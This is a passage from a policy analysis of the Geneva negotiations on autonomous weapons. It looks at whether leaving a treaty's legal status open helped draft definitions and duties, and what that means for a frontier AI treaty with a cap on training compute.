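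Standards have a weakness too, because the people with the most expertise often work for the companies. These experts may favour whatever is easy for their employers to measure, such as perplexity. Independent evaluators and governments would need enough technical staff to challenge those choices.

### Does it help to leave legal status open?

The Geneva parties have postponed the question of legal force twice, in 2023 and in 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement calling the latest result, the November mandate, "a significant step forward", alongside a news report that campaigners found it disappointing. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had some reason to describe the result favourably.

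Postponing the decision on legal form did help with definitions. The United States would not negotiate a treaty, but it helped settle what an autonomous weapon is because agreeing on a definition did not commit it to a treaty. The same definition can be used in a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration.

Duties were much harder to draft while legal status was unsettled, as the chair found in September when no verb suited both a treaty and a declaration. The same dispute returned in November. According to Løvold, delegates were already qualifying the substance on Thursday evening, with a draft saying that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Delegates had not agreed to set legal status aside, and governments that feared the text would become binding weakened its content.

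The seven states with the most ambitious plan had tried the reverse order. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that their proposal set the legal form, a protocol, but listed no specific prohibitions. Opponents could still have argued for mild rules, but not voluntary ones. The seven states were asking for the concession that Russia and the United States were least willing to make, and their proposal failed.

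Drafters of a frontier AI treaty could leave legal status open for definitions, measurements and reporting formats, which are useful whether or not they are binding. They should settle it first for a cap on training, because a government will bargain over $10^{24}$ operations quite differently if the number is only a recommendation. If they can't settle it, they could at least agree that the cap becomes binding on a fixed date unless the members decide otherwise. The phrase "with the presumption of a protocol" would have created a similar default in Geneva, but delegates removed it within hours.
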